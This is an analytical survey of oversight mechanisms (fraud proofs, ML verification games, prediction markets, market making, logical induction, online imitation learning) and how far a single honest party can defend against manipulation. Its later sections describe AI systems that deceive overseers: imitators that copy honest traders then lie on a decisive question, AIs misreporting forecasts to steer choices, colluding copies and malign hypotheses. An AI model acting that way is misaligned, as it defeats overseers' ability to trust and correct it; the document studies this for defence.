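Developers often describe these systems as secure as long as one participant is honest. In the talk *Fraud proofs war*, L2BEAT researcher Donno (2024) argues that exhaustion attacks make security much more complex than that. Nehab and colleagues define "one honest player" as a unit of resources instead of a person. In practice, the honest party must be funded, watching and able to get its moves into Ethereum's blocks. On Arbitrum, it has 6 days and 8 hours to respond before an unchallenged result can become final.

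A false result may go unnoticed because each participant is tempted to leave checking to the others, even though anyone can cheaply run a program that watches Arbitrum and raises an alarm. Arbitrum cites research which found that without a reward for checking, participants at best check only some of the time, at random. If ten independent parties each checked a random half of the results, about one result in a thousand would go unchecked. Arbitrum posts a result about every hour, so one would go unchecked roughly every six weeks.

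A proposal to Arbitrum's token holders, published by Goverland, warned that without financial incentives, perhaps nobody would act as the first honest party. It therefore appointed the Arbitrum Foundation to post results. BoLD also pays defenders 1 percent of the deposits that attackers lose. A larger reward could backfire, because an attacker could place the honest deposits itself and collect it.

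Arbitrum backs up its dispute game with an elected Security Council of twelve members. Any nine of them can change the system's rules immediately, so they can step in if the honest party fails. But nine dishonest members could also overturn the honest party's win in a dispute.

### Disputes about neural networks

Recent work applies these games to machine learning, where a customer pays a company to train or run a model and wants to check that the company did the work. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the customer gives the same job to two or more companies. If their results differ, a referee finds the training step where they diverge, then the single operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking this operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The customer gets the correct result if at least one company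 is honest.

The main difficulty is that neural networks are not fully deterministic in practice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because the 1 disappears when the computer rounds the sum in brackets. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so two honest companies can get different results.

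Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every processor use the same order. On one type of processor, the software made an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model take 98 percent longer to run and 126 percent longer to fine-tune. At least two companies have to do the job, so the customer pays for about four times the usual computing time to run the model. Validity proofs suit rollups but are not yet practical for large models, because a proof would take at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

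The software had so far been designed for models running on a single processor, but companies train large models on many. Arun and colleagues also point out that the companies must be unlikely to collude or to fail for a shared reason, such as renting the same data centre. If every company is dishonest, the referee will accept one of their false results.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts small rounding differences instead of eliminating them. One company runs the model, with a slowdown of 0.3 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Anyone who repeats the computation and finds a difference too large to be a rounding error can start a dispute. A challenger needs about as much computing power as the company it is checking, so the honest overhead in compute is around 1.

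Tolerating differences gives a dishonest company some room to cheat. Yao and colleagues tested two limits on the size of these differences. The first is the largest rounding error mathematically possible, which a referee can calculate without help. Their attempts to change Qwen3-8B's output within this limit succeeded up to 2.4 percent of the time. The second limit comes from measurements on real processors and is 100 to 1,000 times stricter for models of this type. None of their attacks succeeded against it.

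To apply the stricter limit, however, several committee members must repeat the disputed operation and vote on whether the difference is acceptable. This works only if most of the committee is honest. A lone challenger who is well funded, finds the faulty operation and gets every message through can still lose if three members of a five-member committee vote for the false result.

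## Prediction markets and the capital of accurate traders

A share in a prediction market pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event has a 70 percent chance can buy a share for 60 cents and expect to make 10 cents. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so people read the price as a probability. A trader doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument, as a debater does, or defend a calculation before a referee. But its influence on the price depends on how much money it has, and an accurate trader may have very little.

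### How the price weighs beliefs

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out this influence for traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that makes wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. If the price is m and a trader believes the probability is p, which is higher, the trader stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on the event. If p is lower than m, it stakes (m − p)/m against the event. When all traders do this and every purchase has a matching sale, the price is

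w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where wᵢ is trader i's share of all the money and pᵢ is its belief. The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth.

Once the outcome is known, each trader's share of the money is multiplied by pᵢ/m if the event happened and by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) if it didn't. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, with the trader's share in place of the prior probability that the trader is right.

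Suppose an accurate trader has 1 percent of the money. It gives each of a long series of events a 70 percent chance, which is correct, and everyone else says 50 percent. The first price is 50.2 percent, and the trader stakes about 40 percent of its money. Its share rises to 1.39 percent if the event happens and falls to 0.60 percent if it doesn't. Compared with the others' wealth, its own grows by a factor of 1.4 seven times out of ten and shrinks by a factor of 0.6 the other three times. The average gain per question, in natural logarithms (nats), is

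0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

The others start with 99 times as much money, and ln 99 is about 4.6, so the trader needs about 56 questions to match them. At that point the price is still only 60 percent, halfway between the two beliefs. A trader that starts with a millionth of the money needs about 168 questions. After 56 questions, there is roughly a 1 in 20 chance that bad luck has left the accurate trader worse off relative to the others than when it started.

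Smaller errors take longer to correct. If the other traders say 65 percent instead of 50, the accurate trader needs about 816 questions to have as much capital as they do, though the price is also less wrong in the meantime.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the market's predictions can be than its best trader's. They measure a forecaster's loss on each question as ln(1/q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Over any series of questions, the market's total loss exceeds that of a trader with starting share w by at most ln(1/w), even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. For w = 1 percent, this limit is 4.6 nats, which over a thousand questions averages less than 0.005 nats per question.

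But the whole loss can fall on one question. If the trader is certain that an event will happen and everyone else is certain it won't, the price is 1 percent, and the market loses all 4.6 nats at once when the event happens. The trader then owns all the money, but this doesn't help an overseer who has already acted on the price.

Honest traders therefore need enough money before the market opens on a single decisive question, such as whether a model has sabotaged its own safety tests. Suppose they put the probability of sabotage at 90 percent and strategic traders bet as if it were zero. The price stays above 50 percent only if honest traders hold more than 56 percent of the money. Strategic traders may have earned their share by being accurate on earlier questions.

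Honest traders have less influence on the price when they bet cautiously. Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount in case their beliefs are wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who stakes a fraction λ of that amount affects the price as if they had only λ times their wealth. A strategic trader who wants a false price and is willing to lose money to get it has no reason to be cautious. If honest traders hold half the money but stake a fifth of the Kelly amount, while their opponents stake the full amount, honest traders have only 17 percent of the weight in the price.

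### What it costs to move a price, and to move it back

In many markets, a program called an automated market maker takes the other side of every trade. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule is a widely used design. Raising the price from p to r costs a trader b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), and lowering it from p to r costs b × ln(p/r). The market's sponsor chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price.

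The table sets b at $1,000. In each row, a manipulator moves the price away from the true probability and an honest trader moves it back. The honest overhead is the honest trader's stake divided by the manipulator's.

| True probability | False price | Manipulator's stake | Honest stake | Honest overhead | Honest trader's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $1,609 | $588 | 0.37 | $511 |
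| 90% | 50% | $588 | $1,609 | 2.7 | $368 |
| 99% | 50% | $683 | $3,912 | 5.7 | $637 |

The honest trader makes a profit on average in every row, at the manipulator's expense. But shares in a likely event are expensive, so defending a claim that is almost certainly true takes far more capital than casting doubt on it. A larger b doesn't help, because it raises both stakes in the same proportion.

The profit may be too small to attract the capital. In the last row, the honest trader makes 16 percent on average. If the question takes ten years to settle, that is 1.5 percent a year, which is less than many savings accounts pay. A trader can know that a price is wrong and still lack the money, patience or tolerance for risk to correct it. Economists call these obstacles limits to arbitrage.

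Hanson and Oprea (2009) are more optimistic. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, they model a manipulator who wants the price to end up near a target the other traders don't know. The traders allow for the manipulator's average target, so it doesn't affect prices. Greater uncertainty about the target lets informed traders earn more by betting against the manipulator, and this can make prices more accurate on average.

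*Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post by Hanson, explains the idea by comparing manipulators to noise traders, whose trades have nothing to do with the facts and who lose money to anyone better informed. According to the post, the prospect of manipulation attracts informed traders and so improves prices in general, but a manipulator's trade does move the price once everyone else has acted.

The argument assumes informed traders with plenty of money, and it can fail without them. In one laboratory experiment, well-funded manipulators with a single aim misled people who based their forecasts on market prices. An overseer also has to worry about the second of Hanson's two effects. If manipulators make a thousand prices slightly more accurate and one badly wrong, average accuracy improves, but a company may be relying on the wrong price to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

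### An experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how well other traders correct false prices on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency that they could donate to charity at 100 units to the dollar. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose to make a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, make one that lowered it by five, or do nothing. They excluded any market in which such a bet would have cost more than 200 units, or $2.

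Immediately after the bets, average prices in the raised and lowered groups were 10 points apart. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. More than half of the effect of a $2 bet lasted two months, even though the site's prices are generally accurate and automated programs constantly look for mispriced bets.

Traders undid 47 percent of the change within a week in markets where the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question, compared with 23 percent in other markets. They undid 33 percent in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17 percent in the rest. Both differences are only weakly significant.

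In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders who have no other source of information partly adopt the price as their own belief, so they see less reason to correct it. If they adopt it completely, the price never recovers. This may explain why an outside estimate helps, but questions about an unreleased AI system will rarely have one.

The model also shows that traders can have more money than a manipulator and still not fully reverse the manipulation. In one simulation, a manipulator spends about 105 units to raise a price from 50 to 55 percent. Eleven other traders have 1,100 units between them, but they undo only about 40 percent of the change because they dislike risk and disagree about the true probability.

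The effects of manipulation also lasted for days in markets with real money. When Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that people could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved 110 prices by four points each, some up and some down, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the raised and lowered prices shrank from its initial eight points, but the raised prices were still higher on average on each of the next six days.

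It is unclear how far these results apply to markets with millions of dollars in bets. Moving a price there costs much more, but Rasooly and Rozzi expect a change of a given size to last longer, because undoing it is also expensive and a very large bet may look well informed. However, an earlier experimenter placed bets on racehorses, cancelled them before the race, and found that their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Bettors who have watched many races may already agree on what the odds should be, and in Rasooly and Rozzi's model, such agreement makes a market harder to manipulate.

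Accurate AI traders could help to correct prices, but only if someone funds them. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gives each AI model $10,000 to trade on real prediction markets and lets it put at most 15 percent of its account into any one market. These limits are sensible for testing forecasting, but they also prevent the models from materially affecting prices. Under the scoring rule above, a model limited to $1,500 could not restore even the 90 percent price in the table's second row.

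### When a vote decides who was right

All of these calculations assume that the market pays the traders who were right. But somebody has to decide who was right, and a trader who can influence that decision can profit without being accurate.

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, settles its markets through a system called UMA. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the outcome becomes final if nobody disputes it within a set period of two hours to two days. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, with more votes for those who hold more tokens, and those who vote for the losing answer pay a penalty.

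In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. No deal had been signed, but the market settled as "yes". ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that about $7 million was at stake and that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens, 25 percent of all votes, through three accounts. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but didn't compensate them.

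Using three accounts gave the holder no extra votes, and a quarter of the votes could not have decided the matter alone. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, indicates that an answer needs about 65 percent of the votes to pass. If that threshold applied in March, holders of at least another 8 million tokens must have voted the same way.

They were not necessarily dishonest or part of a plot. UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack. *SoK* also points out that the rules reward voters for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. The truth is usually the obvious answer to agree on, but if a large holder publicly backs a false answer early, other voters may follow for fear of the penalty.

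With a 65 percent threshold, honest voters can block a false answer if they hold more than 35 percent of the votes, but need 65 percent to pass a true one. When *SoK* was written, the five largest UMA accounts held 45.6 percent of the votes, enough to block any answer, and the 13 largest held more than 65 percent, enough to pass any answer. Low turnout makes such groups more powerful, as *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) notes.

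Honest traders' wealth does not protect against a false vote. Suppose honest traders hold 90 percent of the money and give an event a 2 percent chance, while a strategic trader holds the other 10 percent and bets as if the chance were 98 percent. The price is 11.6 percent. If the vote falsely declares that the event happened, the honest traders' share falls from 90 percent to 16 percent. One false settlement can wipe out an advantage that took many accurate forecasts to build. It also gives the strategic trader most of the influence over the next price.

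UMA's defence is that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain. This defence is weaker against someone who already owns the tokens. *SoK* adds that a successful attack may lower the token's price, which makes the next attack cheaper.

Few questions reach a vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) reports that in November 2025 people disputed only 64 of about 27,000 proposals in a newer version of the system. Of 27,102 markets that had settled, 28 ended with a different answer from the one first proposed.

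But a market can be both ambiguous and large. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over whether opening Polymarket's American platform to a few testers counted as launching it. In June 2026, traders in a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran disagreed about whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, 2026). A lawsuit filed the following month alleges that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation (Vigna, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, 2026).

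A market on whether an AI system is honest would raise the same difficulty far more often, because people may never be able to observe whether a model meant to deceive its overseers. A peace treaty at least either exists or doesn't, even if people argue about its wording. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes that language models settle most questions and leave the ambiguous ones to people. That would save time, but the hardest questions would still go to a vote.

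### Markets that trade in arguments

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes an AI oversight scheme that requires neither capital nor an observable outcome. The scheme is a game between two AI models and a person.

1. The first model, the predictor, estimates how likely the person is to answer "yes" to a question after hearing all the arguments.
2. The second model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to change this estimate as much as possible.
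3. The predictor sees the argument and makes a new estimate. They repeat this until the estimate stops changing.
4. Training rewards the predictor for estimating the person's final opinion accurately and the adversary for changing the estimate. The overseer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

In the market comparison, a trader can change the probability of an event. If the price is 50 percent and the trader has an argument that will raise it to 80 percent, $100 buys 200 shares that will be worth $160 on average, a profit of $60. An argument that will lower the price to 20 percent earns the same profit through bets on "no". A stable price therefore suggests that no remaining argument would change it much.

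The adversary needs no starting wealth, only the ability to find arguments. If it misleads the person in one round, it can earn a reward in the next by exposing its own trick. This works only if every misleading argument has a reply that the adversary can find and that the person finds more convincing. An obfuscated argument breaks this condition, because finding its flaw may take more compute than the adversary has. Hubinger also acknowledges that the game may settle on a false answer if people find false arguments more convincing than true ones.

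The adversary must also optimize only for its reward in the current round, a property Hubinger calls per-step myopia. Otherwise it might release information gradually, or mislead the person and correct the error later. Moving the person's estimate straight from 50 percent to 90 changes it by 40 points, but moving it down to 10 first brings the total change to 120. Hubinger proposes using the predictor to check both models for signs of planning ahead, and letting the adversary question saved copies of itself to expose lies in its earlier arguments. He thinks planning across several steps should be easier to detect than planning across several debates.

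A comment under the post points out that debate can work with much shorter arguments than market making. Suppose the person must learn the sum of a thousand numbers but can add only two at a time. Two debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single addition in about ten rounds. In market making, the person needs about a thousand arguments to reach the right total. The person could save effort by trusting the predictor's answers to smaller questions, but then two errors may support each other. For example, the adversary might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify "2 + 5 = 8" by citing the predictor's answer that 8 − 5 = 2.

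### Tests and extensions of market making

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with existing language models. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another copy argued for changing it. They continued until the first copy had given ten estimates or its last three were within 20 percentage points of each other. The researchers then compared the first copy's final answer with its initial one.

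Results varied widely across 16 models and five sets of yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Alibaba's Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the question set, and one gained 20 on questions about justice. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, including four of the five for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Some of the gains may come from letting a model reconsider its first answer, which could help without a market.

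The stopping rule is also loose. It counts estimates of 42, 61 and 45 percent as settled, although they switch from "no" to "yes" and back. More importantly, Gho and colleagues assumed both copies took part in good faith. They did not test a deceptive trader or one stronger than the model it was trying to persuade, so the experiment does not measure the honest side's overhead.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making to decisions with more than two options. It starts from a weakness in paying for information as soon as the buyer has seen it. Suppose a buyer gives an event a 10 percent chance, a claim raises this to 40 percent, and further context would lower it to 20 percent. By the paper's measure of value, the claim is worth about 0.31 nats to the buyer without the context but only 0.04 with it, so a seller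 who knows both earns seven times as much by leaving the context out.

The proposed remedy is to let more copies of the AI add information, one after another, until none expects to profit from adding more. A person then judges how much each contribution improved the decision, given everything the copies revealed. A copy that supplies missing context earns a reward, and the one that left it out earns less. The number of copies has no fixed limit, because a fixed group could collude to maximise its total reward, whereas a newcomer could profit by exposing the collusion.

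Honest participants may still be unable to pay the cost of defending true information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which a true piece of information would improve a decision by 1 unit. Making a misleading objection to it costs little, but providing the evidence that answers the objection costs 100 units. No copy will pay 100 to defend an improvement worth 1, so the first copy never reveals the truth. They hope to prove that the harm can't exceed the cost of defending the right information, but have not yet done so. Even if they succeed, the limit on harm in this example would be 100 times what is at stake.

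Both schemes settle a question according to what a person finally believes. When nobody can check the answer, the result is only as good as that person's judgement of the arguments, as in debate.

### Competing forecasts of what an action will do

An overseer can score forecasts of an action against its visible results. But asking an AI what would happen under each of several actions gives it a reason to lie. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) discusses an example in which one action has a 50 percent chance of a good outcome and another has a 25 percent chance. An AI rewarded for accuracy prefers the second because its outcome is easier to predict. If the AI says that the first action has only a 20 percent chance, the overseer takes the second, and the AI scores better than it would by telling the truth. The overseer never tries the first action, so nobody discovers the lie.

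Hudson proposes asking at least two AIs for predictions and rewarding each for how much more accurate it is than the others. An easily predicted outcome then raises every AI's accuracy equally, so none gains by steering the overseer towards it. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for choosing between actions, the overseer takes the best action in every equilibrium. AIs trained this way in a simple simulated environment predicted more accurately, and the training could remove manipulative behaviour learned earlier.

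The scheme requires no capital or majority, but its main theorems assume that every AI knows the true probabilities. Two copies of one model may share the same mistaken belief. They would then be equally accurate, and both would score zero, just as they would if both were right.

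## Logical induction and the starting wealth of honest traders

Honest traders in an ordinary prediction market need their own money, and somebody has to declare who was right. Logical induction, a market in which computer programs trade on unproved mathematical statements, avoids both requirements in theory. The market, introduced in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), automatically gives every efficient trading strategy some starting money and uses proofs to determine which traders were right.

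### Prices for unproved statements

As in a prediction market, a share pays $1 if its statement is true. Each day (one round of the calculation), the market sets a price for every statement, and a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. On day n, the list might contain every statement with a proof of at most n characters. The goal is to price statements accurately before their proofs arrive.

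A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell on day n, with a running time polynomial in n. Its orders must change smoothly as prices change. Otherwise some statements, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents", would have no stable price. A trader that bought this statement below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would trade at every price. If its orders change smoothly, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

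The logical induction criterion is that no such trader can exploit the market. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not, across every combination of truth values that the proofs so far allow. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence is proved on day 10, the trader has risked about $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A market that meets the criterion must therefore raise the price.

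Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results from this one condition. If a fast program can generate an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even when finding its proof would take far longer than n days. If no fast program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

A trader can contribute without knowing what is true. If a statement and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the other without understanding the statement.

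### Building the market

The algorithm has three parts:

- **The budgeter** gives a trader a budget of b dollars. It scales down any order that could lose more than the trader has left, and it stops the trader completely once the trader could already be broke.
- **The trading firm** lists all efficient traders in some order and adds up their orders. Trader number k joins on day k. The firm includes a copy of it for every budget of b = 1, 2, 3 … dollars and multiplies that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b).
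- **The market maker** looks at how the firm's combined orders would respond to prices. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

The market maker keeps the firm's total gain over all days below $1. If a single copy gained more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, its weighted gain would exceed $3. The firm's other traders can lose a weighted total of at most $2, because each has a budget, so the firm would still gain more than $1. Every efficient trader's gains are therefore limited.

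This limit also shows how much starting wealth matters. Suppose the 20th trader on the list has a budget of $1 and knows a pattern that lets it buy, at 90 cents, statements that are later proved. If it reinvested everything, its gains would pass the limit of about $6.3 million at the 149th purchase in a row. The market has to correct its prices before then, so an honest trader needs a place on the list but not a majority or outside funding.

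A trader's place on the list determines when it starts trading. If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a 100-bit program comes at around position 2¹⁰⁰, so it does not start trading until about day 10³⁰. A different order could put that program earlier, but every order puts some traders far down the list.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Nobody can calculate in general when the market will get a price right. Suppose a program could calculate the day by which the price of any provable statement must have passed a given level, such as 99 cents. Anyone could then run the market until that day, and a lower price would mean that the statement has no proof. Repeating this for ever higher levels would let them determine whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do.

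The guarantee also does not ensure a correct answer to any particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a market still meets the criterion if someone changes its prices on a finite number of days. The market could therefore give an overseer wrong answers to a thousand questions about an AI system without violating any theorem.

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. The market maker finds its prices by trying one list of prices after another. If the day's orders mention 100 statements, checking a single list can require going through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say the algorithm is not for practical use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

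Finally, the criterion covers only traders within the permitted running time. An honest trader whose method takes exponential time is not on the list, so the market's prices may never reflect its results. The criterion also does not protect the market from a dishonest outsider with more computing time. Such a trader could work out the digits of π that the market prices at 10 cents, and the theorem does not limit its winnings.

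### A trader that imitates an accurate one

The list of traders includes every efficient strategy, honest or not. One of them might copy an accurate trader on every question until an important one comes up, then bet on the wrong answer. Until then, both make the same trades and the same profits, so no one can tell them apart by their records.

Suppose one honest trader and nine imitators have driven all the others out of the market and hold equal amounts of money. They next bet on the statement that an AI system has sabotaged its safety tests. The honest trader puts the probability at 90 percent and the imitators put it at zero. If the price is the average belief weighted by wealth, as it is among Kelly bettors, it will be 9 percent. The imitators lose their money once the truth comes out, but that is too late for the overseer. If nobody ever proves or refutes the statement, they may never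 lose it.

This doesn't violate the logical induction criterion, because the imitators cause finite damage and the honest trader goes on to profit. Demski (2021) uses "treacherous turn" in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* for any system that performs well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a simplified version of the problem that can be solved exactly. A forecaster takes a weighted average of two experts' yes-or-no predictions. After each question, the forecaster multiplies the weight of any expert who was wrong by a fixed number ε below 1. The honest expert is right with probability μ, while the malicious one always knows the answer and chooses when to lie. Their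 relative weights change only when they disagree, so the malicious expert can copy the honest one's predictions for as long as it likes without losing relative weight.

A malicious expert can even gain weight by telling the truth at first. Suppose the honest expert is right 90 percent of the time, ε is one half, and the malicious expert tells the truth on the first hundred questions. The honest expert will make about ten mistakes, each of which halves its weight relative to the other's. By question 101 the malicious expert has 99.9 percent of the weight, and its first lie determines the forecast almost completely. In the same way, an AI system that knows more than its honest reviewers could come to be trusted more than they are.

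If the malicious expert has to choose all its answers in advance, its best long-run strategy is to lie every time. It soon loses its influence, and the forecaster's average error is 1 − μ, the same as the honest expert's. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, analyse a malicious expert that adapts. It lies, then tells the truth until a mistake by the honest expert restores its weight, then lies again. With μ = 0.9, ε = ½ and equal starting weights, this raises the average error from 10 to 11.5 percent. They prove that no strategy can raise the average error above 1 − μ² in the long run, which is 19 percent here.

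Bayraktar and colleagues also found that the long-run average error returns to 1 − μ if the forecaster reduces the penalty for mistakes over time, in proportion to 1/√t at question t. Over 10,000 questions, their bound limits the forecaster's total error to about 118 more than the honest expert's. But a malicious expert could still cause those extra errors on the hundred questions that matter most.

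### Malign hypotheses

An imitator made by adding an instruction to an honest program would usually be longer than the original. An instruction to lie on day 1,000,000, for example, needs about 20 extra bits to specify the date. Many prediction schemes halve a program's starting weight for each extra bit, so this imitator would start with about a millionth of the honest program's weight. It could do little harm unless there were many others like it.

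Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some dishonest programs could have a much better starting position. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument at length. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings may develop in it.
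2. These beings may work out that somebody elsewhere is using the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions.
3. They can arrange for some part of their universe to contain correct predictions of what that person will observe, which makes the program that simulates them look accurate.
4. When a prediction matters enough, they change it to suit their own aims.

An honest program has to specify both the laws of our universe and where in it to find the data that the predictor sees. Specifying the location can take many bits. A program that simulates beings may need fewer, because those beings can work out for themselves which data are worth predicting.

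*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of prediction that would be open to such an attack. A person in a sealed room thinks about a question for a year, and a predictor tells everyone else in advance what the person will conclude. A malign program that has predicted everything correctly so far could give a false answer, and nobody would find out for a year.

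Some people think the argument proves too much. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes having believed that if a sound method of prediction takes seriously the possibility of being in a simulation, then so should we, and there is no attack. Wyeth later changed position somewhat. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another objection, that the simulated beings would have to understand the predictor well enough to control it while using less computation than the predictor does. A reply accepts that a malign program needs a more efficient algorithm than the predictor's, but points out that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

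Logical induction has the same weak point, though it involves no simulated universes. It also combines many programs whose inner workings nobody has checked, and a program needs only a good record to keep its influence.

### Asking a person when the models disagree

When a price weights traders by wealth, a rich majority of imitators can outvote one honest trader. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a rule that instead lets a single well-supported model block a decision. The system learns to act as a particular person would. It keeps a list of models of that person and updates their weights by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts.

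At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight. It takes a model seriously if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose.

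Suppose the person reviews code. Models A and B would let sabotaged code through, and only model C correctly predicts what the person would do. With α at 5 percent, the imitator considers all three models.

| | Weight | Ordinary code: approve, reject | Sabotaged code: approve, reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 90%, 10% | 95%, 5% |
| Model B | 30% | 80%, 20% | 90%, 10% |
| Model C | 9% | 85%, 15% | 5%, 95% |
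| Lowest probability | | 80%, 10% | 5%, 5% |
| Asks the person | | 10% | 90% |

A weighted average of the three models would approve the sabotaged code about 85 percent of the time, but the imitator approves it without asking the person in only 5 percent of cases. If the imitator asks and the person rejects the code, model C's weight rises from 9 percent to more than half, and models A and B lose most of their influence without having done any damage.

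The rule works only if the true model is on the list and keeps enough weight for the imitator to consider it. If the true model's starting weight is w, the probability that it always keeps enough weight is at least 1 − α/w. When α is a thousandth of w, that probability is at least 99.9 percent. The true model can therefore start with far less than a majority of the weight, but choosing α requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on how to do this.

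A small α makes the imitator more cautious, so it asks more questions. Let θ be the probability that it asks at a given step, and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of θ³ over all steps, however long the imitator runs, is on average at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum is finite, so the questions become rarer over time. But if α stays at a fixed fraction of w, cutting the true model's starting weight to a tenth raises the limit on the sum ten thousandfold.

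In their test, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It had about half a million models to choose from, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions, about one in every 67 steps, and no client left. If all the models started with equal weight, the formula's limit here is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so results in practice can be far better than the theorem guarantees. However, every model described a client-relations employee with fixed habits, so the test included no model that behaved well until an important moment and then changed.

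Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would be very unlikely with the person in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. This result matters most for safety, but the upper limit it places on the event's probability under the imitator falls extremely slowly as the event becomes rarer. With the settings of the restaurant test, the limit gives no information about events more likely than roughly one in 10^(10¹⁹).

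### How many questions would a person have to answer?

Cohen presented the work as a defence against hidden malign programs in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the discussion, Christiano described a case that no rule of this kind can handle efficiently. There are N models, one true and the rest malign, and N decisions. On one decision, all the malign models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each other decision, a different malign model raises a false alarm while the rest answer correctly.

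On every decision, the imitator sees one model disagree while all the others agree. The dissenter is the true model on one decision, but the imitator cannot tell which, so it has to ask about every decision. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic model of a person. Cohen agreed that the number of questions could not be lower in this case and said the proven bound was worse.

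Cohen argued that the case is unrealistic at the start, because most wrong models are bad at predicting people and each answer would eliminate a large fraction of them. The difficult phase begins only when the remaining models can all predict well, and the outcome then depends on how much weight the malign models have relative to the true one.

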